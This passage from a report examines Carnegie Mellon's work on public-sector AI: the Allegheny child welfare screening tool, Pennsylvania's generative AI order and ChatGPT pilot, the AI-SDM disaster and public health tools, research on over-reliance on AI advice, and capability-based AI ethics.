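Their finding is therefore useful to an agency that hands out scarce help, but it does not settle the dispute over COMPAS, where a false positive may mean time in jail. They also used historical data, and they studied only one characteristic at a time, which means that adjusting for race might leave a gap by sex. An American agency that used a separate cutoff for each race could face a legal challenge even if the method worked well.

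### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County has used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in child welfare since 2016. The county developed the tool with a research team based at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. Carnegie Mellon researchers have mostly studied it from outside, often with the county's cooperation.

A case starts when someone, such as a teacher or relative, calls a hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, as *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes. A call worker records the allegation and can look up the family in county records, which hold hundreds of pieces of information about the children and adults involved. The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. The call worker and a supervisor then decide whether to send a caseworker to investigate. According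 to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which Chouldechova co-wrote, the county meant the score to help when a call gave too little information to judge the danger, and its guidelines strongly encouraged investigation for the highest scores.

The score estimates the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years, which the designers used as a stand-in for serious maltreatment. It does not measure whether the allegation is true. *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes that workers concentrate on whether the child is safe now. A toddler left alone today may get a low score if the family has little history with the county, and a minor complaint about a family with a long file may get a high one. Foster care placements also depend on decisions by caseworkers and judges. If they were too quick to remove children from some kinds of families in the past, a model that predicts removals accurately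 will reproduce the mistake.

The tool is only moderately accurate even at predicting removals. An internal county report from 2019 put its AUC at 0.72, according to *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a similar tool elsewhere. If you picked at random one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the first would have the higher score 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

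Critics have focused on race and poverty. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, including several at Carnegie Mellon, found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated was 9 percentage points when workers made the decisions, and would have been 20 points if the county had relied on the score alone. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the workers reduced the tool's bias by overriding erroneous decisions.

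County officials replied that the comparison was hypothetical, because workers had always been free to disagree with the score. This is a fair point about how the county used the tool, but the comparison is still a warning to any agency that might want to save money by relying on the score alone. A gap in investigation rates does not by itself prove error, since some groups of children may face more danger than others. It is impossible to tell from the available data how much of the gap is justified, because the data cover what agencies did and not what happened in every home.

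The evidence on human oversight is more encouraging. A technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the family and could override the score. But *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also cites interviews in which workers said they had learned very little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. Some made a game of guessing the score to understand it better. Distrust may have protected families from incorrect scores, but it would also lead workers to ignore correct ones.

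The objection about poverty concerns the county's data, which links records from 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health care, drug and alcohol treatment and jail bookings. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues argued in 2023 that a family's presence in such records may reflect its income more than any danger to a child, so the tool could subject families to extra scrutiny because they are poor. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the creators' reply that the records may be justified because they make predictions more accurate. The tool's accuracy is measured against removals, which weakens this reply. If poor families lose their children more readily than richer ones for the same conduct, data on poverty will improve the prediction without identifying more children in danger. The tool has reportedly also drawn legal scrutiny for using information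 about disability.

Stanford researchers who evaluated the tool for the county in 2019 were more positive. They found that workers had become somewhat better at choosing which children to investigate, and that the racial gap in case openings had narrowed. They did not find that workers had become more consistent with one another. The critics and the evaluators can both be right, because the critics describe what the score would do alone and the evaluators describe what workers did with it.

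Researchers and students from Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Minnesota also sought the views of people with direct experience of the child welfare system, including parents and former foster youth. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) used 90-minute focus groups of four or five people. Many participants feared that predictive tools would make existing problems worse, and some suggested using data to help families or to examine the agency itself. People who volunteer for such a study may have had worse experiences than most, but they raised the question of whether the county should predict this outcome at all, which accuracy tests don't address.

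The county also uses prediction in Hello Baby, a program that identifies families with newborns who might benefit most from extra support. *AI Mismatches* contrasts this program with the screening tool. Hello Baby needs only moderate accuracy to be valuable, while a false alarm from the screening tool can contribute to separating a family unjustly. Using much the same data can therefore be acceptable for offering support but dangerous for screening.

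Better data do not guarantee fairer results, even when the agency is offering help. Allegheny County replaced an interview-based questionnaire for homeless people with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which combines three models based on county records into a score from 1 to 10. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) found that the old questionnaire had tended to give white clients higher scores, and that the new scores were similar across racial groups. But the racial gap in who received housing did not shrink. Eligibility rules and a separate survey for people with few records, which the new model did not change, still affected the outcome.

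### Helping to reopen the state in 2020

Pennsylvania turned to the university for a different kind of decision tool during the pandemic. In April 2020, Governor Tom Wolf's administration was planning how to lift restrictions on businesses and travel. According to the university's *CMU Dashboard Will Help Inform State Decision-Makers During Pandemic*, there was no ready-made tool for deciding when a state should reopen. Ramayya Krishnan, then director of the Block Center, took part in the work.

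The dashboard combined data from the state's labor, human services, economic development, revenue and health departments. TribLive, a Pittsburgh-area news outlet, reported that the dashboard would account for workers' exposure to the virus, local hospital capacity, supply chains and the economic cost of staying closed. Officials could also use it to compare the effects of different choices, such as reopening one industry before another.

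The governor's plan also included a rule of thumb, which the law firm Klehr Harrison described to its clients as fewer than 50 cases per 100,000 people over 14 days, or fewer than 100 cases in a county of 200,000. By early June the state was using broader measures: whether cases were stable or falling, whether health workers were monitoring the contacts of infected people, whether fewer than 10 percent of tests were positive, and whether hospitals had filled no more than 90 percent of their beds. Sixteen more counties, including Allegheny, moved into the least restrictive "green" phase on June 5.

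The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania said that it "continues to use risk-based metrics from Carnegie Mellon University", but did not explain how much weight it gave them. Updates came twice a week, but it is not possible to say whether the university's work led any county to reopen earlier or later, since the state's own measures might have led to the same dates.

### The 2023 order on generative AI

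Wolf's successor, Josh Shapiro, came to Carnegie Mellon on September 20, 2023, to sign an executive order on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The visit also marked a new agreement between his administration and the Block Center, according to the university's *Gov. Shapiro Visits CMU — Birthplace of AI — To Sign Executive Order*.

The full order, *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2023), sets ten values for agencies to follow: accuracy, adaptability, employee empowerment, equity and fairness, innovation, mission alignment, privacy, proportionality, safety and security, and transparency. Some of these come with specific duties. An agency that uses generative AI to create content for the public must disclose that use, along with "what Bias testing was done, if any". An agency could therefore disclose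 that it did no testing, although the section on fairness requires agencies to test for bias.

The order created a Generative AI Governing Board to review agencies' requests to use the technology and recommend rules for buying it. The board has twelve seats, all for state officials or people they designate, including the governor's chief of staff, the chief information officer and the deputy secretary for procurement. It meets monthly and advises the Office of Administration, which runs the state's personnel and computer systems. It can consult outside experts and must let labor groups comment, but neither has a vote. The order says that it gives nobody a right to sue the state.

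Allegheny County's screening tool falls outside the board's work because it belongs to a county, and the order applies to agencies under the governor. The tool also produces a score, while the board oversees generative AI. The order directs the Office of Administration to consider the ten values in work involving automated decisions of any kind. But the board dealt mainly with chatbots and similar tools, while the university's strongest research on public agencies was about risk scores.

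According to Carnegie Mellon University, Block Center experts ran workshops for board members on the basics of AI, on privacy and security, and on using procurement to govern AI. Center staff also met monthly with the state's director of emerging technologies to plan activities, discuss the ChatGPT trial and find faculty who could help.

In a project for Pennsylvania's Office of Administration, six Heinz College graduate students compared the state's goals for generative AI with those of neighboring states and built a tool to help employees define a problem and choose a suitable kind of AI for it. An employee with a backlog of handwritten forms, for example, might find that text-recognition software would work better than a chatbot. The university's accounts do not include the number of employees who used the tool. The center also proposed a readiness toolkit, a yearly index of AI in all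 50 state governments, and a conference in Harrisburg.

Later that September, Pennsylvania announced a partnership similar to Carnegie Mellon's with a Pennsylvania State University center, and the University of Pennsylvania has also advised the state. Having several advisers makes it hard to trace any one policy to the Block Center, particularly since the order set the ten values before most of the advice began.

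### The ChatGPT trial

In January 2024 Pennsylvania and OpenAI announced a trial of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organizations that does not use what employees type to train new models. The state gave accounts to 175 employees in 14 agencies, and 48 percent of the participants had never used ChatGPT. *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), published by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, is the main account of the results.

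The Office of Administration invited its employees to volunteer and handpicked the first group to include a range of jobs. Other volunteers joined later, including people from other agencies. Employees joined in five groups between March 2024 and February 2025. They received a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks and another at the end, and could join weekly focus groups. The state collected 599 surveys from 136 employees.

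Writing and drafting made up 36 percent of the uses they reported, research and learning 27 percent, and summarizing 13 percent. One team used ChatGPT to help reduce 93 technology policies to 34. The original policies ran to more than 500 pages and bound every contractor. A personnel specialist built a version of ChatGPT that could search 3,600 job descriptions to answer questions about how to classify a position.

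In the final survey, participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes. Over 85 percent described their experience as somewhat or very positive. The estimated saving is about a fifth of a state employee's seven-and-a-half-hour day, which would be a large gain across a workforce of some 80,000.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gain would be so large. The participants were volunteers and, according to the report, did not represent the workforce. Employees who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys, so the report's figure of 4 percent who did not use it is probably too low. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says that the 95 minutes applied to days when people used AI, and that almost half the participants were sporadic users. Nobody timed the work or compared it with that of similar employees without access.

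People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but that does not make people's estimates more reliable. In a much larger British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot, civil servants themselves estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day.

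The state could have gotten a better answer at little extra cost. It was already admitting volunteers in stages, so it could have chosen at random who went first and compared their output with that of the volunteers still waiting. Many researchers at Carnegie Mellon could have designed such a test.

The report is more convincing on what went wrong, because employees gave specific examples. One said that ChatGPT's answers to legal questions were "almost never correct" and that it cited cases that did not exist or did not contain the law it described. It also invented links and struggled with text from PDF files. At the start, participants expected to use it for six tasks on average, but they reported using it for half as many. Some were too busy to learn how to use it, and others were unsure what information they could enter, even though the state had rules on this. The trial ended in March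 2025, and newer models make fewer such errors, so these examples are a poor guide to what employees would experience now.

Carnegie Mellon had a supporting role. The report thanks the Block Center for "consultative support and expertise" and lists the state's own digital services office as the contact for questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon* says the center's staff oversaw the student project during the trial. The university's president said that scientists and engineers at Carnegie Mellon and OpenAI had "shaped" the trial. That may be true of its planning, but the published accounts do not identify any design feature that came from the university.

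Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025) made clear that the time estimate came from exit surveys. A state announcement later that year left out the caveats, saying that the 175 participants "saved an average of 95 minutes per day" when using AI, although only 136 had given feedback and the figure was their own estimate.

### From 175 users to more than 3,000

That announcement, Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University*, was mainly about a new agreement for the university to advise the state on AI. The state and the university presented the agreement in 2025 at a conference they co-hosted in Pittsburgh. Fox-Sowell's *Pennsylvania taps Carnegie Mellon University for AI advisory services* reported that the agreement would help the state write policy, assess risks and develop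 its oversight system. Risk assessment brings the university closer to decisions about particular systems than the earlier workshops did, but neither account names a system the university would assess.

By April 2026, more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI, and about 6,500 more were taking the required training. One of the state's digital services managers told Nihill (2026), in *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout*, that the state began with the uses it considered least risky. For example, AI now checks documents that people upload when they apply for benefits such as food aid. If a pay stub is too blurry to read, the applicant can send a better copy right away instead of waiting weeks for a caseworker to ask for one.

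The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* reports that the system had scanned nearly 400,000 documents since October 2025 and flagged about 30 percent, or roughly 120,000, as possible problems. The announcement does not give the share of flags that were correct or the effect on applicants' waiting times. The state also rebuilt its chatbots for unemployment benefits and taxes. These match a question to an answer that staff have already approved and pass anything else to a person, so they cannot invent a rule. The benefits chatbot now handles about 65 percent more customers without human help, though some of them may have given up before getting an answer.

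Employees have also gained some protection. After the trial began, Steve Catanese, president of a union local that represents 10,000 state workers, asked for a formal agreement on AI. The state agreed that people would review and guide what generative AI produces, and Shapiro wrote to employees that he did not intend to replace them with it. In March 2025 he set up a group in which union members and managers from the Department of Human Services discuss AI. The state says it used the group's suggestions to improve its online benefits system. Later state guidance prohibits managers from using generative AI to decide whom to hire.

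The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026) gives the fullest independent account of the state's use of AI as of August 2026. Only 721 employees had ChatGPT Enterprise, at $25 a month each, or about $216,000 a year. Most others used tools that cost the state nothing extra. State rules prohibited entering personal or confidential information and required human involvement in anything generative AI produced. Experts from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania answered the state's questions as needed.

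Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked the newspaper whether the people who check AI's work have enough training to notice subtle errors. Call workers in Allegheny County caught some bad scores because they had separate information about each family and could overrule the tool. A state employee who asks ChatGPT to summarize a 90-page report and does not read the original has no comparable way to spot a mistake.

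Shapiro has since widened his attention from the state's own use of AI to the AI industry. In 2025 his administration celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on AI and cloud computing campuses in Pennsylvania. In August 2026 he signed an order that removed AI data centers from the state's fast track for permits and required developers to pay their own power costs, according to *Pennsylvania just made itself one of the hardest US states to build* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order makes building much harder for developers who do not meet strict standards, but it does not ban data centers (Meyer, 2026, *What Shapiro's new data center order does — and doesn't*). The Block Center's new project on model data center ordinances addresses the same issue at the town level.

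On September 17, at an AI summit in Pittsburgh, Shapiro called on the federal government to rein in the development of AI and to press China for "practical guardrails" to reduce the danger to the public (Koscinski and Potter, 2026, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*). His 2023 order and most of Carnegie Mellon's advice to the state have dealt with how state employees use AI. A governor has little power over how companies in other states or countries build their models, so Shapiro asked Washington to act on development.

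## AI for public health and disaster decisions

After a hurricane, an emergency manager usually has more damaged places than crews to send. She has to decide where to send them within hours, often with roads flooded and phones down, and she may have handled only one or two similar storms before. AI-SDM, the institute that Carnegie Mellon leads, develops software for emergency managers and for public health officials who have to ration vaccines, nurses or phone calls. It also studies how people make such choices. In *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making*, Aupperlee and Kish quoted the institute's director, Aarti Singh, as saying that the best uses of AI in these fields would also depend on understanding human decisions better.

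### Partners and research strands

NSF pays the institute $4 million a year. AI-SDM's *Student Onboarding Handbook* (2025) lists 30 senior researchers, split almost evenly among AI, social science and education. Fourteen are at Carnegie Mellon, four are at Harvard, and the rest are at nine other institutions, including Penn State, Boston Children's Hospital, Texas A&M and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. If the senior researchers shared the money equally, each would get about $133,000 a year, perhaps enough for one doctoral student and some equipment. This probably explains why members often build on projects they had already started.

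The foundational research has four strands. Cleotilde Gonzalez, the co-director, and Christopher Dancy of Penn State model how people reason. Jeff Schneider and Simon Du develop AI that can make decisions when conditions keep changing and goals conflict. Ariel Procaccia of Harvard and Aaditya Ramdas look for ways to combine the judgments of several people and AI systems. Kun Zhang and Peter Spirtes work on cause and effect, so that an official could ask, for example, whether sending a crew to a different town would have worked better.

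Other members take the results to users. AI-SDM lists Maimuna Majumder of Boston Children's Hospital and Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon as its public health leads, and Robin Murphy of Texas A&M and Terri Adams of Howard University as its disaster leads. Paul Lehner of MITRE studies why agencies adopt or refuse AI advice.

In principle, researchers start a project by studying how people make a decision. They turn the findings into a model, test it on past data or in a simulation, try it in an exercise with agency staff, and then use it in a real operation. No project has clearly completed all of these steps. The institute's work on maternal health includes a model of human behavior that nobody has deployed. Emergency managers have used its damage-mapping system in real hurricanes, but that system analyzes photographs and contains no model of human choice.

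### How instance-based learning works

Gonzalez's main tool is instance-based learning, a theory she published with two colleagues in 2003. It holds that people decide by remembering similar situations and how they turned out. Each remembered case, or "instance", consists of the situation, the choice and the outcome. *Understanding and Enhancing Human Decision Making in a Dynamic World*, from Gonzalez's laboratory, DDMLab, describes a cycle in which a person recalls such cases, picks the option that looks most promising and stores the result as a new case. *Cognitive AI*, by Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the institute's use of the theory in public health and in simulated rescue teams.

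Seow, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the prediction of individual engagement in recommendations using cognitive models*, give the mathematics. The model first calculates an activation for each case i, a measure of how readily it comes to mind:

A_i = ln( Σ_j (t − t_ij)^(−d) ) + μ Σ_k w_k (Sim_k − 1) + σξ

The first term adds up the past occurrences of a case, with recent ones counting more. Here t is the present, t_ij is the time when case i occurred for the jth time, and d is the rate at which memories fade. The second term lowers the activation of cases that differ from the present one. Sim_k is the similarity on feature k, from 0 to 1, w_k is the weight the person gives that feature, and μ sets how much similarity matters overall. The last term adds random noise, because memory is unreliable.

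The model then converts activations into retrieval probabilities:

P_i = e^(A_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(A_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the model spreads its attention. At a low temperature, the most active memory dominates. Finally, the model gives each option a blended value, which is the average of its past outcomes u_i weighted by those probabilities:

V = Σ_i P_i u_i

Suppose an emergency manager is deciding whether to evacuate a town. She has ordered an evacuation twice before. Four seasons ago the storm hit and the order saved lives, an outcome worth 60 on some scale. Last season the storm turned away, and the pointless evacuation cost her 30. Both storms looked just like this one, so the similarity term is zero. With a decay of 0.5, no noise and a temperature of 1, the model gives:

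| | Storm that hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons ago | 4 | 1 |
| Activation | ln(4^−0.5) = −0.69 | ln(1^−0.5) = 0 |
| e^A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retrieval probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Value of outcome | 60 | −30 |
| Contribution to blended value | 20 | −20 |

The blended value of evacuating is zero, so if her one experience of waiting had a value of 5, the model predicts that she will wait. A plain average of the two evacuations would be 15, which would favor leaving. The real disaster counts half as much as the false alarm only because it happened longer ago.

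Similarity can reverse this. Suppose last season's storm was much weaker than the present one and had a similarity to it of only 0.3, with μ and the feature's weight both set to 1. Its activation would fall to −0.7, about the same as the old hurricane's. She would then be equally likely to recall either storm, the blended value would rise to about 15, and the model would predict an evacuation.

These predictions describe what she would do, which may be a poor guide to what she should do. A tool that copied her would repeat her mistake. A better use of the predictions would be to identify when a recent false alarm is likely to mislead her, and then show her the older case.

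### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening. Staff can call some of them personally to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more mothers than staff can reach.

Seow and colleagues tested whether instance-based learning could help choose which mothers to call. They had records of 12,000 mothers over 40 weeks in 2022 and used 210 of the 5,400 who had received a personal call early on. They built a separate model for each mother. It stored her past weeks as cases, each described by how much she had listened the week before and how long it had been since her last call. They trained the models on the first 25 weeks, then used them to predict how much each mother would listen in each of the next 14.

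The average error was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, trained on all the mothers together. The individual models also sorted the mothers into types. For 62 of them, for example, the time since the last call was especially informative, which suggests that they respond to calls.

The researchers then simulated a program that could call six mothers a week. A model estimated how many weeks each mother would keep listening with a call and without one, and the program chose the six with the highest ratio of the first number to the second. A mother who would listen for eight weeks with a call and four without has a ratio of 2, so she would rank ahead of one who would listen for 20 weeks with a call and 16 without. The researchers counted a mother as engaged if her listening level was at least 0.25.

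| Method of choosing | Average share of mothers engaged |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 61.1% |
| Taking turns | 55.7% |
| Instance-based learning | 55.6% |
| Random choice | 54.3% |
| No calls | 46.2% |

The more accurate predictor did no better than calling mothers in turn. Seow and colleagues suspect that their simulation was biased. They had to estimate how mothers would have reacted to calls they never received, and they used another LSTM to do it, which probably favored the LSTM in the comparison. The accuracy result also calls for caution because the mothers received no personal calls during the 14 test weeks. The test therefore showed how well each model predicted listening without a call, but program staff need to know how much a call would change listening.

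Cai and colleagues write that such models are meant to direct limited help to those most likely to benefit. The simulation does not show that they can do this, and only a field trial could determine whether they can.

A related method has better field evidence. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports on SAHELI, which ran from 2020 to 2025 and scheduled ARMMAN's calls with a "restless bandit" model. Such a model divides scarce help among many people whose behavior can change whether or not they receive it. Large field studies found that mothers stayed more engaged and that some of their health behaviors improved. Milind Tambe of Harvard, an AI-SDM member who co-wrote the simulation study, has long worked with ARMMAN. But SAHELI began three years before the institute did, so its results are evidence for the general approach more than for the institute's NSF-funded work.

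### Mapping storm damage

The institute's most widely used tool is CLARKE, which labels damaged buildings and roads in aerial photographs. Tom Manzini, a doctoral student at Texas A&M, developed it with Murphy, his adviser. Manzini and Gottron say in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that specialists used to take days to do this work by hand. The team trained CLARKE on images from ten major disasters. People, including high school students, had labeled the damage to more than 21,700 buildings in those images. The team also ran tabletop exercises with Florida's emergency managers, who particularly liked maps of passable routes.

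Florida first used CLARKE in a real emergency in 2024. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that CLARKE assessed 222 buildings after Hurricane Debby and 193 after Hurricane Helene. Public building outlines often did not line up with the drone images, and this misalignment reduced performance by at least 39.1 percent until someone corrected it by hand.

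Pennsylvania also tried CLARKE after the remains of Debby flooded Tioga County. The state sent a plane to photograph the river, and *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) reports that it collected 456 gigabytes of images. CLARKE performed poorly on them, probably because its training data included no mountains.

On May 19, 2026, drone teams from Florida and Missouri took part in a larger test, an exercise run by Florida State University. Each team flew over a site, stitched the photographs into a map on a laptop and sent it to a data manager, who ran CLARKE, checked the output and passed it to emergency managers. The software took three and a half minutes on average, but uploading a map took about an hour, even with the phone network intact.

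*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the building assessments were "mature". On nine maps with 320 buildings, CLARKE had a micro F1 score of 0.834, which normally equals the share of correct labels when each building gets one. But only 31 of the buildings had any damage, so a program that labeled every building undamaged would have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was a weak test of the software's accuracy, since no disaster had occurred. The result does show that CLARKE can run on unfamiliar maps without manual realignment, which is useful progress since 2024, but not how reliably it would find destroyed houses.

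CLARKE's road assessments failed, labeling 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5 percent. On the largest urban map, which had almost 23 kilometers of road, it labeled half as damaged. Shadows, dark tar and misaligned road lines all caused errors. In a disaster, such errors could send ambulances on long detours around open roads. Manzini and colleagues say this part of CLARKE is not ready for use, although Manzini and Gottron say emergency managers used its road assessments in 2024.

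Participants said they were satisfied with CLARKE's output. This is encouraging for adoption but weak evidence of quality, because emergency managers see the finished map and cannot easily spot mistakes in it. Manzini and colleagues therefore want a data manager with machine learning skills to check every map, and they warn that developers who skip this check could be legally liable. They also want drone teams to run CLARKE in the field to avoid the slow upload. These aims conflict unless each team has its own expert or CLARKE can flag doubtful labels, a feature the researchers plan to work on.

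### When people follow wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, accepting incorrect AI advice, from under-reliance, rejecting correct advice. People who trust AI more will usually under-rely less but over-rely more, so a tool's designers should not treat greater trust as success.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* measured the effects of correct and incorrect advice on 370 university students who assessed résumés. The students were right 68.2 percent of the time without advice, 72.7 percent with correct advice and 57.6 percent with incorrect advice. These figures combine advice from an AI and advice from a person. Incorrect advice lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as correct advice raised it. If those effects stayed constant, advice would have to be correct more than about 70 percent of the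 time to improve accuracy on average. Explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

Research on doctors supports the same conclusion. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations of AI recommendations can increase clinicians' trust but may also make them trust incorrect recommendations too much.

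People seem to reject more incorrect AI predictions when they have more time. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), an AI-SDM-funded review of 51 studies, describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with incorrect predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi's team proposed giving people more time when the AI is less confident. That would be hard to do in disasters, where time is short. It also works only if the AI provides a confidence level that is a good guide to its errors, which CLARKE does not yet do.

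Agencies could also tell users how accurate a tool is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to detect lies. When they had a poor AI adviser and didn't know its accuracy, they did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered once they learned how accurate it was. Telling users is easy, but the figure has to be right for the conditions in which they use the tool. An agency that told users CLARKE was 83 percent accurate would mislead them about its performance after a tornado.

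Another option is to show the advice after people have made their own judgment. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and in one condition they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. Delaying advice can reduce over-reliance, but people then also reject correct advice more often.

Members of the public can trust a medical chatbot's wrong advice and overlook its correct advice. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that 300 people, who did not know the source of the advice, rated AI answers as more trustworthy than doctors', even when the AI was wrong. In research described in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but users did not always notice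 or remember it. The same chatbots did much better when researchers gave them the cases directly.

Most of this evidence comes from students, patients and volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. Professional emergency managers might be more skeptical, or they might defer more when they are exhausted. AI-SDM is building a platform that could test this. Dai and Gottron's *Development of a Disaster Simulation Research & Training Platform* describes a game, made with the American Red Cross, in which players distribute shelter, food and staff as floods spread and infrastructure fails. An AI adviser suggests moves, and researchers can alter its suggestions and record whether players follow them. Dai and Gottron report no results yet. The obvious first experiment would be to have the adviser recommend a serious mistake to experienced Red Cross staff to see whether they follow it.

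### Rare disasters and cautious agencies

The game may also help with a shortage of data. ARMMAN's program produces a new record for every mother each week, but a county may go decades without a major flood. CLARKE's training images come from only ten disasters, and Domfeh and Dancy list scarce labeled data as a common limit on such systems. Instance-based learning needs less data for each person, but fitting a model to one mother still took 25 weeks of records. A simulation can produce thousands of floods, though it contains only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include.

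Agencies may not want the tools. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* drew on workshops with American emergency managers and found that most remained cautious, partly because they could not see how AI systems reached their conclusions. Cost and communications are also obstacles. Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions that his team's data had quickly overwhelmed its Starlink satellite connection during Hurricane Ian.

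Research covered by StateScoop in August 2026 found more than 1,100 AI products for emergency management. Many are for monitoring hazards and assessing damage, and fewer are for preparedness or recovery. But RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) says that almost no publications describe what it would take for agencies to adopt these products. MITRE's strand of the institute's work could help fill this gap, particularly if it compared decisions made with and without AI.

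CLARKE had an advantage that most products lack, because David Merrick of Florida State University, a member of AI-SDM, also manages Florida's drone response. In a *Student Spotlight* from AIVO, the hub for NSF's AI institutes, Manzini called having such experience within the team "invaluable". It helped the researchers build a tool that fit the way Florida works. Merrick also co-wrote the paper that calls AI damage assessment "operationally normalized and accepted", so adoption by a state with no one on the team would be stronger evidence for that claim.

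### Funding in 2026 and beyond

NSF pays AI-SDM's five-year award one year at a time. The grant year starts in June, and the institute says NSF must approve its progress at an annual review, usually in late May, before releasing the next installment. On that schedule, the institute is in its fourth year and the award ends in May 2028.

Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the White House has proposed cutting the budget of NSF, which funds AI-SDM, by 54.7 percent. According to George Mason University, the request would also eliminate NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. That could hurt AI-SDM's social scientists even if the institute kept its own award, since many researchers in those fields depend on NSF for other grants.

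Congress makes the final decision, and it largely rejected similar cuts for fiscal year 2026 (APS News, 2026). A House committee held a hearing on the new request in July. The AI institutes also have more political support than much of NSF's work. In July 2025, NSF and two corporate partners announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, and AIVO (2025) presented the investment as part of the White House's AI plan.

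There is no public sign that AI-SDM has lost its award. Manzini and colleagues credited it with supporting their work in October 2026, and AI-SDM's *National/Local News* lists new activity through late November. NSF expects the institute to support itself when the grant ends, although it may be able to apply for more federal money. In June 2026, AI-SDM announced a partnership with Meta to develop AI emergency response tools. Corporate money could keep such projects going, but a company has less reason to fund experiments on when people should ignore its product.

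## Ethics research on what AI owes people

An AI system can be accurate and treat every group alike and still do nothing for the people it affects. A hospital's chatbot might give correct answers to patients of all backgrounds but never tell them anything they could act on. The two leaders of the K&L Gates Initiative, the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari, have tried to define what it would take for an AI system to benefit someone. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies* describes the initiative's purpose similarly, as making sure that AI enhances people's "rights, wellbeing and agency". Other researchers at Carnegie Mellon have asked members of the public what they want from AI.

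### Why avoiding harm is not enough

Building an AI system takes time and money and always leaves some risk of harm. London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that only a benefit can justify these burdens. But roughly half of published AI ethics frameworks do not mention benefit, and many of the rest define it so loosely that a developer's revenue would count, even if it came from a product that did not work.

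London and Heidari look instead at the person affected, who may not even be a user. A job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her résumé. They build on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. A bicycle, for example, adds little to the life of someone who cannot ride or whose town has no safe roads. In symbols:

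b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for a person's resources, including money and information, c for characteristics such as health and skills, and s for social conditions such as transport and local customs. The function f is the way the person uses the resources, and b is the resulting combination of activities and states, which can be thought of as a possible life. The set of all the lives a person could reach is Q. Two other sets matter more:

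- Q* contains the lives in Q that reach a minimum level of every basic capability. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with other people. The minimum does not depend on what the person happens to want.
- M contains the best lives in Q by the person's own considered values. Each life gets a separate score for each of the person's goals. It belongs in M if no other available life is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

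London and Heidari refuse to add the scores into a single total, as many economists would, because a total implies that enough money could make up for any loss, including a loss of dignity.

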